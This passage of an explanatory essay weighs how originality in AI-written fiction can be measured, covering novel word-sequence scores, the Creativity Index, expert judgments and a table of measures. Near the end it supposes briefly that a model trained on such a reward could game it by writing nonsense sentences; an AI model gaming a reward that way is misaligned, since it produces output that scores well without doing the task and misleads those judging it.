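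The score depends on the length of match the researchers choose. A more serious fault is that new wording can score well even when it makes no sense or describes something familiar. If the sentence ended "with eleven damp Tuesdays" instead, it would be nonsense but get the same score, provided those words were also new. "Up went the aged lighthouse man, and soon his lantern shone" could score 100 percent while describing a very familiar event in AI fiction. The measure can also miss a surprise made of ordinary words, such as the single word "Goose" that creates the effect in the story about the "DUCK!" notes.

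The 66.2 percent lead that Lu and colleagues found for professional authors in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* comes from a measure of this kind. *The Reader is the Metric* explains that their Creativity Index estimates how much of a text a program could reconstruct from snippets found on the web. Training models on human preferences lowered their scores by about 30 percent. The 66.2 percent is a relative difference in scores, so an average of 50 for authors and 30 for models would give roughly that lead. It doesn't mean that two-thirds more of the authors' ideas were new.

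The result still suggests that models use more ready-made phrases than professional authors do. But Padmakumar and colleagues got a conflicting result, so even this conclusion may depend on which models are tested and how phrases are counted.

Such measures also agree poorly with expert judgment. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan and colleagues found that rarer expressions were more likely to seem creative, yet about 91 percent of those in the top quarter for novelty did not seem creative to expert writers. Both findings can be true because creative expressions are uncommon in any prose. If 3 percent of all expressions were creative and 9 percent of the rarest ones were, the rarest expressions would be three times as likely as the average expression to be creative, but 91 percent of them still would not be.

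This kind of count might therefore help compare large amounts of text, since small differences add up over thousands of sentences. It is a poor way to judge a single story and a worse training reward, because a model could raise its score by writing sentences like the one about damp Tuesdays.

### Which measures can bear on originality

A measure of originality should give a low score both to an old plot retold in new words and to nonsense. The table shows how each measure in this section would probably score them.

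| Measure | Old plot in new words | Grammatical nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| General readers' enjoyment | Often high | Low |
| New word sequences | High | High |
| Range of meaning within a text | Depends on the plot | Often high |
| Experts reading one story | High, unless they know the plot | Low |
| Distance from the plots of many existing stories | Low | Often high |

No single measure shows both whether people enjoy a story and whether its plot is original. General readers' ratings are good evidence of enjoyment, but a reader can enjoy a plot that thousands of others have already read. Even experts can't recognise every borrowed plot, especially one taken from a model's other stories.

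Experts are nevertheless better placed than the other judges when researchers ask them directly about originality, as in the 2023 test, and not just which story they prefer. The rarity scores of Russell and colleagues are useful because they compare how stories are built and largely ignore the wording. But the scores cover only the stories in one collection and can't show whether an unusual story is good.

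Automatic searches and expert judgement would work best together. A program could search published fiction and the model's other stories for the closest plots, and expert readers could see those matches before judging what the new story adds. They could then recognise a familiar plot in fresh prose and reject a story that differs from the others only because it makes no sense.
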